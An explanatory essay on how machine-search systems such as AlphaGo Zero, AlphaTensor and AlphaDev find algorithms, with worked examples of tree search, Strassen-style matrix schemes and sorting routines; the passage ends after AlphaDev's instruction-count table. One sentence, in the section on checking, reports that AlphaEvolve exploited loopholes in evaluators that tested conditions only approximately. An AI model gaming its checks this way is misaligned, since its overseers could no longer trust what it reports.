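# How unlike human work are the algorithms and proofs that machine search discovers?

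## What it means for a machine-found solution to be unlike a human one

Machine search finds algorithms, mathematical objects and proofs by generating many candidates and keeping the ones that do well on a test. The idea is old, but since 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built several systems in which neural networks choose the candidates. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev found faster ways to multiply matrices and to sort short lists. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found new constructions, which are explicit mathematical objects, such as sets of points, whose existence proves a bound. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils.

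When an algorithm or proof found by machine search looks strange, the strangeness might come from a very wide search in pursuit of an unusual goal, or from an alien way of thinking. It also matters whether people can rely on a result that nobody can explain.

### The propose-and-score loop

All of these systems run a version of the same loop. A generator proposes a candidate, an evaluator (also called a verifier) checks and scores it, and the scores guide the next proposals. The objective is the quantity the search tries to improve, such as the number of multiplications in a recipe or the running time of a program. The loop suits problems that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) call "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve" in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. ASudoku solution, for example, takes a minute to check but much longer to produce.

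*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the search loop with a problem about networks of 50 points. A version with five points, A to E, can be worked by hand. The task is to draw as many links between the points as possible without closing a triangle or a four-sided loop. In this version, the score is the number of links, minus 2 for every triangle or four-sided loop.

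The search starts with the links AB and AC, for a score of 2. It tries adding BC, but that closes a triangle and lowers the score to 3 − 2 = 1, so it rejects BC. It then adds AD, which raises the score to 3, and AE, which raises it to 4. The drawing is now a star with A at its centre. Adding any of the six missing links would join two outer points and close a triangle through A, for a score of 5 − 2 = 3. Removing a link also gives 3. The search is stuck at 4 because any one change lowers the score, even though a higher score is possible. Researchers call this a local optimum, and they call the method hill-climbing.

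Another run starts from AB and BC. Adding CD and then DE makes a chain that scores 4. Adding AC would close a triangle and adding AD would close a four-sided loop, both of which are forbidden, but adding AE makes a pentagon, which is allowed and scores 5. The chain was therefore one link from the answer, while the star, with the same score of 4, could not be extended at all. This is the practical reason for keeping several candidates, or for looking some steps ahead before settling on one.

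A lot also depends on how the score is built. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, the goal is to find cylinders that all touch each other. They could have counted the touching cylinders, but a score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful, presumably because it rewards near misses.

### Reinforcement learning with tree search

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. Tree search looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, with the network suggesting which to try. DeepMind combined the two in its programs for the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) gives the clearest account and describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from its rules alone.

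Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the outcome from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search then plays out imaginary continuations. At each position it takes the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When a continuation arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages of all the moves that led there.

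As a made-up example, let the bonus be exactly P/(1 + N). Move X has a probability of 0.7, six tries and an average value of 0.2, so its sum is 0.2 + 0.7/7 = 0.3. Move Y has a probability of 0.2 and no tries, so its sum is 0 + 0.2/1 = 0.2. The search therefore tries X again. Suppose this try returns a value of −0.5. The average for X drops to 0.1 and its sum to about 0.19, so the search tries Y next. A move with a low initial probability can therefore still win if the moves with higher probabilities turn out badly.

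AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these continuations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and favored the moves the search had visited most. These were usually much better than the moves favored by the network's raw probabilities. Training therefore pushed the probabilities towards the search's choices, and the value towards the game's actual winner. The improved network then guided a stronger search in the next round. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in roughly three days.

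*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) turned this into AlphaZero, a general design that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The design doesn't require an opponent or a board. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which is built on AlphaZero, and *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which extends the design. Both systems treat writing an algorithm as a single-player game.

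### Evolutionary search over programs

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, alters the better ones, scores the results and repeats. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the candidates are computer programs, and a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code) alters them.

In the five-point example, a program with the single instruction "join the first point to every other point" draws the star and scores 4. Asked for a variation, a language model might return "join each point to the next, and the last to the first", which draws the pentagon and scores 5. Rewriting one instruction thus takes the search from the star to the pentagon, whereas adding and removing single links left it stuck at the star.

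Georgiev and colleagues argue that many of the objects mathematicians care about have short descriptions as code, while countless messy local optima may have none, so a search among programs tends to find structured objects. A call to a language model takes far more computation than adding a link to a drawing, but the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. When they wanted only a good object, however it was found, they instead evolved search heuristics, which are rules that tend to give good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Each heuristic runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds, so one slow call to the language model starts a fast search through millions of candidates.

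AlphaGo Zero stored what it learned in the numerical parameters of a neural network. Romera-Paredes and colleagues left FunSearch's language model unchanged throughout the search, so its progress accumulated in the population of programs, which a person can read as text.

### Move 37

Inhuman play became a public topic in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Hassabis (2026), who founded and leads DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Just after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. One of the program's makers told MIT Technology Review that the move had surprised them too.

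That figure is weaker evidence of an inhuman mind than it sounds, because people sometimes depart just as far from habit. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 for Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game. Much of AlphaGo's play was not strange. An observer of its earlier match against the European champion Fan Hui told Scientific American that one could not tell from the games which player was human, except by the program's time management and a certain calmness.

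Two descriptions of AlphaZero's play seem to contradict each other. According to MIT Technology Review, Hassabis told a conference that AlphaZero plays in a "third, almost alien, way", neither like a human nor like a program. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had analysed thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, found in it a "very human sense of consistent purpose" (quoted in Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018). Both could well be right, because moves that no player would consider can still add up to a plan that a player recognises.

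### Product, route and explanation

"Unlike human work" can mean three things. It can mean that the move, program or proof doesn't look like something a specialist would have made, that the system found it differently from the way people do, or that nobody can explain why it works.

How a Go program learned can be a poor guide to how strange its moves look to people. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a short history of the project, AlphaGo started by learning from thousands of expert human games. It later played move 37, which is famous for its oddity. AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, but during training it found corner sequences that professionals have long played. Players could explain those sequences because they had written the commentary on them.

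After learning textbook corner sequences, AlphaGo Zero came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It also learned in an unusual order, coming late to "ladders", long capturing chases that are among the first things a human beginner learns. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, which was self-taught, beat it within the first 24 hours of its own training. They take this as a hint that AlphaGo Zero's strategy was "qualitatively different to human play". The result is good evidence that the moves differed from human ones, but it does not settle what kind of thinking produced them, since a player with ordinary ideas and better judgement would also depart from the experts.

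The chess results have the same mixture. Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that AlphaZero independently found the twelve most popular human openings.

Even the route alone allows more than one answer. For a single decision a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a conventional chess engine tens of millions, according to Silver and colleagues in their 2018 account. By the amount of search, AlphaZero stands closer to the grandmaster than the engine does. By the origin of its knowledge it stands further away, because human experts wrote and tuned the engine's rules for judging a position, while AlphaZero worked out its own. (Researchers later found human-understandable concepts in its network even so, as Doggers reports in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*.)

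### Reading, checking and understanding

A program is readable if a person can follow it line by line, which is easy to mistake for having an explanation of it. People understand the program when they can say why it works and predict where it will fail or generalise.

A program can be easy to read without revealing where it stops giving the best result. Suppose the goal is to draw as many links as possible between a set of points without making a loop of fewer than five sides. The instruction "join each point to the next, and the last to the first" is as readable as a program gets, and with five points it gives the best possible drawing. With seven points it gives a ring of seven links, but drawing a hexagon and linking the seventh point to two opposite corners gives eight, and the shortest loop still has five sides.

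One of FunSearch's programs generates a set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that inspecting the code, after simplifying it by hand, gave them "a degree of understanding" of the set. People cannot easily interpret the search heuristics evolved by Georgiev and colleagues, but they can still study the objects those heuristics find. Any question about whether people understand a result therefore has to specify whether it concerns the object or the program that found it.

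Checking every case can prove a claim without explaining why it is true. For example, five points have ten possible links, each present or absent, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 drawings. A computer can score them all in an instant and find that none scores more than 5. A short argument explains why. Five links among five points must close a loop, and because triangles and four-sided loops are forbidden, the loop must pass through all five points. Any sixth link would cut across this pentagon and close a triangle. The argument also gives a hint about seven points, because the seventh point can be linked to two opposite corners of a hexagon without closing a triangle or a four-sided loop.

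A check can also be less reliable than it looks. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in their evaluators. For example, an evaluator might test a condition such as positivity only approximately, at separate points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. Formal proof prevents errors of reasoning because the author writes the argument in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program checks every step. But a mathematician may accept such a proof completely and still have little idea why the theorem is true.

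## AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication played as a game

AlphaTensor applied AlphaZero's method for playing board games to matrix multiplication, the school algebra operation that underlies computer graphics, weather simulation and neural networks. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* that companies spend so much on hardware for matrix multiplication that even a small saving has a wide effect.

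### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. In a 2×2 matrix A, let a₁ and a₂ be the top row and a₃ and a₄ the bottom row, and number B and the result C in the same way. The school method multiplies rows of A by columns of B:

- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

That takes eight products. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The last column below shows his method applied to a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

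| Product | Formula | Where it goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | +c₁, +c₄ | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ | (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | +c₃, −c₄ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | +c₂, +c₄ | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| m₄ | a₄(b₃ − b₁) | +c₁, +c₃ | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ | (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | −c₁, +c₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ | (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | +c₄ | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | +c₁ | −2 × 15 = −30 |

For c₂, the method adds m₃ and m₅, which gives a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄. The a₁b₄ terms cancel, leaving the correct entry, a₁b₂ + a₂b₄. In this example, m₃ + m₅ is −2 + 24 = 22. The method also gives the correct values for the other three entries, 19, 43 and 50.

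Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the school method needs 4, too many to justify saving one multiplication when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can themselves be matrices. Adding two 1,000×1,000 blocks takes a million additions, while multiplying them by the school method takes a billion multiplications, so avoiding one of the eight block products saves much more work than the extra additions create.

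Strassen's method can also compute each of the seven block products, using blocks half the size, and so on down to single numbers. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices this way takes ten halvings, and so 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) products instead of 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion). More generally, a recipe that multiplies n×n matrices with R products can be applied at k levels to multiply matrices of size N = nᵏ with Rᵏ products, which is N to the power logₙ R. This exponent is 3 for the school method and about 2.807 for Strassen's.

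A method works on blocks only if it never swaps the order of its factors, because AB and BA usually differ when A and B are matrices. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd had a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 products, but it swaps factors, so it doesn't work on blocks.

A fixed recipe of this kind is called a scheme, and its rank is the number of products it uses. The rank of a matrix format is the lowest rank of any scheme for that format. In 2022 mathematicians still didn't know the rank for 3×3 matrices. The best known scheme, Julian Laderman's from 1976, uses 23 products.

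### A scheme as a sum of tensors

Three lists of coefficients describe each of Strassen's products. The lists u and v give the combinations of A's and B's entries that are multiplied, and w gives the product's coefficient in each entry of the result. For m₅, u = (1, 1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 0, 1) and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0).

Matrix multiplication can be represented as a cube of numbers, called a tensor. For 2×2 matrices the cube has 4×4×4 cells, one for each combination of an aᵢ, a bⱼ and a cₖ. A cell holds 1 if aᵢbⱼ is one of the terms added to get cₖ and 0 if it isn't, so eight of the 64 cells hold 1.

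A product contributes uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ to each cell. A cube built from three lists in this way is a rank-one tensor. The tensor for m₅ has four non-zero cells. The cells for a₁b₄ and a₂b₄ are −1 in the c₁ layer and +1 in the c₂ layer. A scheme is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up to the cube that describes the task.

### TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for such a sum into a single-player game, TensorGame. The game starts with the cube for the chosen matrix size. At each move, the player chooses three lists u, v and w and subtracts their rank-one tensor from the cube. The game ends when every cell is zero, and the moves then form a scheme with one product per move. Each move has a reward of −1, so for 2×2 matrices the school method scores −8 and Strassen's method −7.

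Suppose the player opens with m₅. In the c₂ layer, the subtraction clears the 1 at a₂b₄ but leaves a −1 at a₁b₄. It also puts two new 1s into the c₁ layer, so the board has ten non-zero cells instead of eight. Playing m₃ next clears the c₂ layer but adds two cells to the c₄ layer, which keeps the total at ten. If the player saves m₁ for last, eight cells are still non-zero just before the final move, which clears them all.

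A player who judged each move by how many cells it cleared would never find this. No move can clear more than one cell at the start, and the school method clears one with every move, so such a player would follow it to the end and need eight moves. The star in the five-point problem is the same kind of trap. To avoid it, AlphaTensor needs a network that estimates how many moves a position still requires.

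The game stops after 125 moves, which is also the number of multiplications the school method uses on the largest board in the experiments, 5×5 by 5×5. If non-zero cells remain, the player receives a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of moves still needed. Fawzi and colleagues compute the bound by slicing the remaining cube into ordinary matrices and adding up their ranks, which are easy to calculate. For the starting 2×2 board, the bound is 8. Without this penalty, a player could do well by using up its moves without clearing the board.

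For ordinary arithmetic, the lists may contain only whole numbers from −2 to 2. This keeps the arithmetic exact, although Fawzi and colleagues concede that the restriction may rule out efficient schemes with other coefficients. A move for 4×4 matrices still involves choosing 48 coefficients from five options each, so there are more than 10³³ possible moves, compared with a few hundred in a Go position.

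### Why an empty board is a proof

An empty board means that the moves add up to the starting cube, cell for cell. For 4×4 matrices there are 16³ = 4,096 cells to compare. The comparison involves only the coefficients, not the numbers in the matrices, so it proves that the scheme works for every pair of matrices, which testing on examples could not do. The check is also exact, so it has no loopholes like those AlphaEvolve exploited.

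Anyone with enough patience can check AlphaTensor's schemes by multiplying out the brackets, and a computer can do it instantly. Tammy Kolda, an independent consultant who has worked on tensor decomposition, told Communications of the ACM that AlphaTensor was "a messy way to get to an algorithm that you can't actually verify". Her complaint is reasonable about the network, since nobody can follow why it selected one move over another, but it is wrong about the schemes.

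The check does not show that a scheme is the shortest possible. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers usually round. Fawzi and colleagues calculated a factor that governs how far rounding errors can grow, where lower is better. The factor is 144 for two levels of Strassen's method and ranges from 136 to 1,046 for AlphaTensor's schemes with the same number of products.

### How AlphaTensor learned to play

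AlphaTensor keeps AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search, with some changes. The network cannot assign a probability to each of 10³³ moves, so it samples 32 and the search considers only those. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaTensor evaluates a position by the best quarter of the outcomes that the network predicts, because TensorGame has no opponent and no luck, and one excellent game is worth more than many decent ones.

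Breaking a cube into a few rank-one tensors is very hard, but adding rank-one tensors to make a cube is trivial. Fawzi and colleagues therefore made five million cubes from random rank-one tensors and trained the network to recover those tensors. These synthetic cubes have different properties from the cubes for matrix multiplication, but the network did much better when trained on both kinds than on either alone.

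They also let AlphaTensor play most of its games in a random change of basis, which rewrites the cube in new coordinates. The new cube looks different but needs exactly as many moves, and AlphaTensor can translate any solution back to the original coordinates. It had 100,000 sets of coordinates to play in and needed to succeed in only one.

To measure each ingredient's effect, Fawzi and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the search for 4×4 schemes in ordinary arithmetic. The full system reached 49 products. Without the changes of basis it reached 58, and when trained only on demonstrations, with no games of its own, it reached 60. Without the demonstrations it reached 64, no better than the school method, so reinforcement learning was not enough by itself. AlphaTensor started with no knowledge of existing schemes, but people chose to represent the problem as a cube of numbers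 and supplied the changes of basis and the demonstrations.

### The schemes it found in 2022

Each row of the table gives the number of products for one format. For example, "3×4 by 4×5" means a matrix with three rows and four columns times one with four rows and five columns.

| Format | School method | Best known before | AlphaTensor, modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
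| 2×2 by 2×2 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 27 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×5 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 80 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 125 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

The result that drew the most attention was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The previous record, 7 × 7 = 49, came from applying Strassen's method at two levels and had stood for half a century. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, which has just the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Applied recursively, it reduces the count by a larger proportion as the matrices grow. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes 47⁵, or about 229 million, multiplications instead of 282 million, and the exponent that describes how the count grows with matrix size falls from 2.807 to below 2.778.

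Plus and minus are the same modulo 2, so a scheme found modulo 2 might also work for ordinary numbers if given the right signs. Fawzi and colleagues tried this with a logic solver, which proved that no choice of signs works for any of their 47-product schemes. Some other 47-product scheme might still exist for ordinary numbers. Communications of the ACM reported the drop from 49 products to 47 without mentioning that it applies only modulo 2.

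The 76-product scheme for 4×5 by 5×5 has no such restriction. The previous record of 80 came from cutting the first matrix into two 2×5 halves and using a 40-product scheme from 1971 on each. Fawzi and colleagues also combined AlphaTensor's new schemes with older ones to improve the records for more than 70 larger formats, with sides of up to 12. Other researchers and programs have since beaten some of these records.

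Training on some formats helped AlphaTensor with others. When it trained on all the formats together, it found the 47-product scheme, but when it trained on 4×4 matrices alone, it got no lower than 49. A fresh copy that started with solutions for 3×3 by 3×4 and for 3×4 by 4×4 quickly found a 47-product scheme again, while a copy with only one of the two did not. Mathematicians also work up from smaller cases, but nobody has described what the network carried over.

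Larger matrices are harder because the number of possible moves grows quickly with their size. Alhussein Fawzi told Communications of the ACM that they may require combining machine learning with more traditional mathematical techniques.

### Schemes made for one chip

AlphaTensor could also optimize for speed. Fawzi and colleagues added a reward based on how fast each correct scheme ran on a particular chip. They split 8,192×8,192 matrices into a 4×4 grid of blocks and searched for the fastest way to combine the blocks.

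The resulting scheme ran 8.5% faster than the standard routine on an Nvidia V100 graphics chip, and another scheme ran 10.3% faster on Google's TPU v2. Two levels of Strassen's method gained 4.3% and 6.6% on the same chips. When Fawzi and colleagues ran each AlphaTensor scheme on the other chip, the gains shrank to 2.8% and 4.4%.

Fawzi and colleagues announced speed gains of 10–20%, but at the top of that range, more of the gain came from Strassen's method than from AlphaTensor. On the Nvidia chip with 20,480×20,480 matrices, AlphaTensor's scheme was 23.9% faster than the standard routine, and Strassen's method was 21.3% faster. The researchers also left out the time for cutting up the matrices and reassembling them, arguing that good code could make it negligible. They acknowledged that hand-written code can often beat the automatic compiler they used.

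The fast schemes do more additions than Strassen's method, but they run faster because the compiler can merge the extra additions with neighbouring operations. They look odd because the objective was running time on that chip. A mathematician counting operations would have no reason to choose such a scheme, but an engineer timing code on the chip might.

### Reading the schemes beside human ones

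A scheme AlphaTensor found for multiplying a 2×3 matrix by a 3×3 matrix is short enough to illustrate its output. It uses 15 products, which equals the 1971 record, while the school method uses 18. These are five of the 15, with each matrix's entries listed row by row.

| Product | u (A₁₁ to A₂₃) | v (B₁₁ to B₃₃) | w (C₁₁ to C₂₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₅ | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0 |
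| h₆ | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| h₇ | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| h₈ | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| h₉ | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0 |

The second numbers in the w lists give C₁₂ = h₅ + h₆ − h₇ + h₈ + h₉. Multiplying this out leaves A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂ + A₁₃B₃₂, as it should. The terms containing A₂₁ and A₂₂, which come from a row of A that C₁₂ doesn't depend on, cancel. The table is readable, but it gives no reason for choosing these products over others.

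Mathematicians proved in 1978 that all schemes for multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications are the same scheme in different coordinates, so AlphaTensor could not have found one more alien than Strassen's.

The difference shows up with 4×4 matrices, where the human scheme with 49 products can be explained in one line as Strassen's method applied to blocks and then again inside the blocks. Before AlphaTensor, this was the only known way to reach 49. AlphaTensor found at least 14,235 other schemes with 49 products, and no change of coordinates can turn any of them into Strassen's or into one another. Fawzi and colleagues sorted the schemes into 38 types by the ranks of their coefficient lists, written as 4×4 matrices, and 37 of the types were new.

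These schemes are also messier. Strassen's method, applied twice, has 432 non-zero coefficients, while AlphaTensor's schemes have between 455 and 636. Only about 0.2% of them stay the same when u, v and w trade places in rotation. A person designing a scheme by hand would value that symmetry, because roughly a third of the products would determine the rest. AlphaTensor's reward counted only moves, so it did not favor tidy schemes.

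Fawzi and colleagues wrote in their announcement that AlphaTensor ended up "surpassing the realm of human intuition". That is fair for the 4×4 schemes, which nobody had found by building on Strassen's idea. It is less convincing as a contrast between machines and people, because researchers had already spent years using numerical optimisation and logic solvers to search for schemes. A logic solver had found thousands of new 23-product schemes for 3×3 matrices.

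### When people could see the pattern

Fawzi and colleagues gave no comparable explanation of the 47- and 76-product schemes, but they explained some of AlphaTensor's other solutions. In one test, AlphaTensor worked in arithmetic modulo 17 and looked for a fast way to compute a circular convolution, an operation that slides one list of numbers around another. For lists of four numbers, its coefficients included rows such as 16, 13, 4, 1, which are all powers of 4 modulo 17. When Fawzi and colleagues reordered the columns and wrote each entry as a power of 4, they found that the table was the discrete Fourier transform, a familiar tool in applied mathematics.

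The other case led to a new theorem. In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and the diagonal is zero. The known methods for multiplying an n×n skew-symmetric matrix by a vector used roughly n² products. AlphaTensor found many schemes with fewer products for each of n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Fawzi and colleagues noticed that a good number of these shared an unusual structure, in which one factor of every product was a single entry of the matrix or the vector.

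For n = 3, let the rows of the matrix be (0, p, q), (−p, 0, r) and (−q, −r, 0), and let the vector be (x, y, z). The first entry of the answer is py + qz, the second is −px + rz and the third is −qx − ry. With the signs rearranged slightly, the method uses these products:

- p(y − x), q(z − x) and r(z − y), one for each pair of rows;
- x(p + q), y(r − p) and z(−q − r), in which each entry of the vector multiplies the sum of the matching row.

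The first entry is p(y − x) + q(z − x) + x(p + q), because x(p + q) cancels the terms −px and −qx. The second is p(y − x) + r(z − y) + y(r − p). The saving comes from computing p(y − x) once and using it in both rows. Row 1 needs p(y − x) and row 2 needs −p(x − y), which are equal. In exchange, each row needs one correction term, x(p + q) in row 1 and y(r − p) in row 2.

That makes n(n − 1)/2 shared products and n corrections, or six in total for n = 3. All six add up to zero, so the last can be computed from the other five without another multiplication. The same argument gives a total of (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 for every n. For n = 100 this is 5,049 products, compared with 9,900 for the school method with the zeros left out. No method can improve on this by more than lower-order terms, because the matrix has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries.

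## AlphaDev: sorting routines one instruction shorter

AlphaDev, which DeepMind built on the same design as AlphaTensor, searched for faster ways to sort a few numbers. A library's sorting function usually splits a long list into shorter ones until each has only a handful of numbers, then runs a small routine written for exactly that many. Sorting one long list runs these routines many times, so even one wasted instruction is worth removing. In 2023 Mankowitz and colleagues reported that AlphaDev had cut the best human routine for three numbers from 18 processor instructions to 17, a change small enough to check by hand. A standard C++ library has since adopted some of AlphaDev's routines.

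### From a sorting network to a list of instructions

A sorting network is a fixed list of steps called comparators. Each one compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three comparators can sort any three numbers by comparing the second position with the third, then the first with the third, then the first with the second. Given 3, 1, 2, the first comparator changes nothing, because 1 and 2 are already in order. The next swaps 3 and 2, which gives 2, 1, 3, and the last swaps 2 and 1, which gives 1, 2, 3.

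The positions to compare never depend on the numbers, so the processor can run the same instructions every time without branches, which are jumps to different parts of a program. This technique was known before AlphaDev. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, used branchless networks as the small routines inside quicksort, a standard sorting method. They expected no real advantage based on the number of comparisons and swaps, but the code ran significantly faster on modern processors.

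A processor works on values in registers, a small set of storage slots. A comparator takes four instructions. One copies a value to a spare register, one compares two values, and two "conditional moves" each copy a value only if the comparison came out a certain way. The spare copy is necessary because the first conditional move may overwrite a value that the second has to copy. Three comparators therefore take 12 instructions. Loading three numbers from memory and writing them back takes six more, for a total of 18.

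The table follows a listing in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* by Justine (2023), a C library author, with the registers renamed P, Q, R and S. The last two columns show the four registers after each step for two inputs.

| Step | Instruction | Input 3, 1, 2 | Input 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Load the numbers into P, Q and R | 3, 1, 2, – | 1, 3, 2, – |
| 4 | Copy Q to S | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 3 |
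| 5 | Compare R with Q | not smaller | smaller |
| 6 | If smaller, copy R to S | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 2 |
| 7 | If smaller, copy Q to R | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 3, 2 |
| 8 | Copy P to Q | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| 9 | Compare R with P | smaller | not smaller |
| 10 | If smaller, copy R to Q | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| 11 | If smaller, copy P to R | 3, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| **12** | **Copy Q to P** | **2, 2, 3, 1** | **1, 1, 3, 2** |
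| 13 | Compare Q with S | not smaller | smaller |
| 14 | If not smaller, copy S to P | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| 15 | If smaller, copy S to Q | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 2 |
| 16–18 | Write P, Q and R back to memory | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

### The swap move

The "AlphaDev swap move" leaves out step 12. With the input 3, 1, 2, P then holds 3 instead of 2, but step 14 overwrites either value with 1. With 1, 3, 2, step 14 does nothing, but P already holds the right number.

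This works for any inputs A, B and C. After step 11, P still holds A, S holds the smaller of B and C, and Q holds either A or the larger of B and C. If Q is not smaller than S, step 14 replaces the value in P. If Q is smaller than S, it is smaller than both B and C, so it must be A, which is already in P.

The argument depends on the comparison of B and C in step 5. Suppose a programmer leaves out the first comparator, puts 3, 2 and 1 in P, S and R, and starts at step 8. The result is 1, 2, 3 with step 12 but 3, 2, 3 without it, which loses the 1.

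Mankowitz and colleagues express the same saving in a formula. The last two comparators normally put min(A, B, C) in the first position. Once an earlier comparator has ensured that B ≤ C, min(A, B) is enough.

### The copy move

The "AlphaDev copy move" applies the same kind of shortcut to a network that sorts eight numbers. Three of the network's comparators act on four values, A, B, C and D, and the second output is max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier comparators ensure that D is at least min(A, C), so D cannot affect the minimum, and max(B, min(A, C)) gives the same result with one fewer instruction.

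For example, the values A = 3, B = 1, C = 5 and D = 4 meet the condition, since D is at least min(3, 5) = 3. Both formulas then give max(1, 3) = 3. If D were 2, the old formula would give 2 and the new one 3, so the shortcut can fail outside the network, where the condition isn't guaranteed.

### How AlphaDev writes a routine

AlphaDev plays a single-player game called AssemblyGame, named after assembly language, the written form of processor instructions. Each move appends one instruction to a program. The game's state consists of the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. After steps 1 to 7 above, for example, the state would include the register values 3, 1, 2, 1 for one test input and 1, 3, 3, 2 for another.

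The reward combines correctness with either the program's length or its measured running time. Correctness is measured by comparing the program's outputs with the correctly sorted lists. A single wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise correct program, which makes the game hard to learn by trial and error.

One part of AlphaDev's neural network processes the program's text, and another processes the contents of the registers and memory. The network suggests instructions for the tree search to try, and it separately predicts the program's correctness and running time. Because of those predictions, AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

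AlphaDev started without any example routines, but Mankowitz and colleagues narrowed its choices. They ruled out pointless moves, such as two comparisons in a row, and fixed the order in which AlphaDev used registers and read memory.

AlphaDev's developers also chose the objective to suit the type of routine. For routines that sort exactly three, four or five numbers, they rewarded short programs, because program length and running time were almost perfectly correlated in their tests (0.98 to 1.00). Variable routines, which accept any list up to a given length, need branches, and program length did not reliably predict their running time. The correlation was 0.65 for lists of up to three numbers, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, so in the last case longer programs tended to be faster.

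### The instruction counts

The table gives the lengths of the routines when AlphaDev optimized for length.

| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

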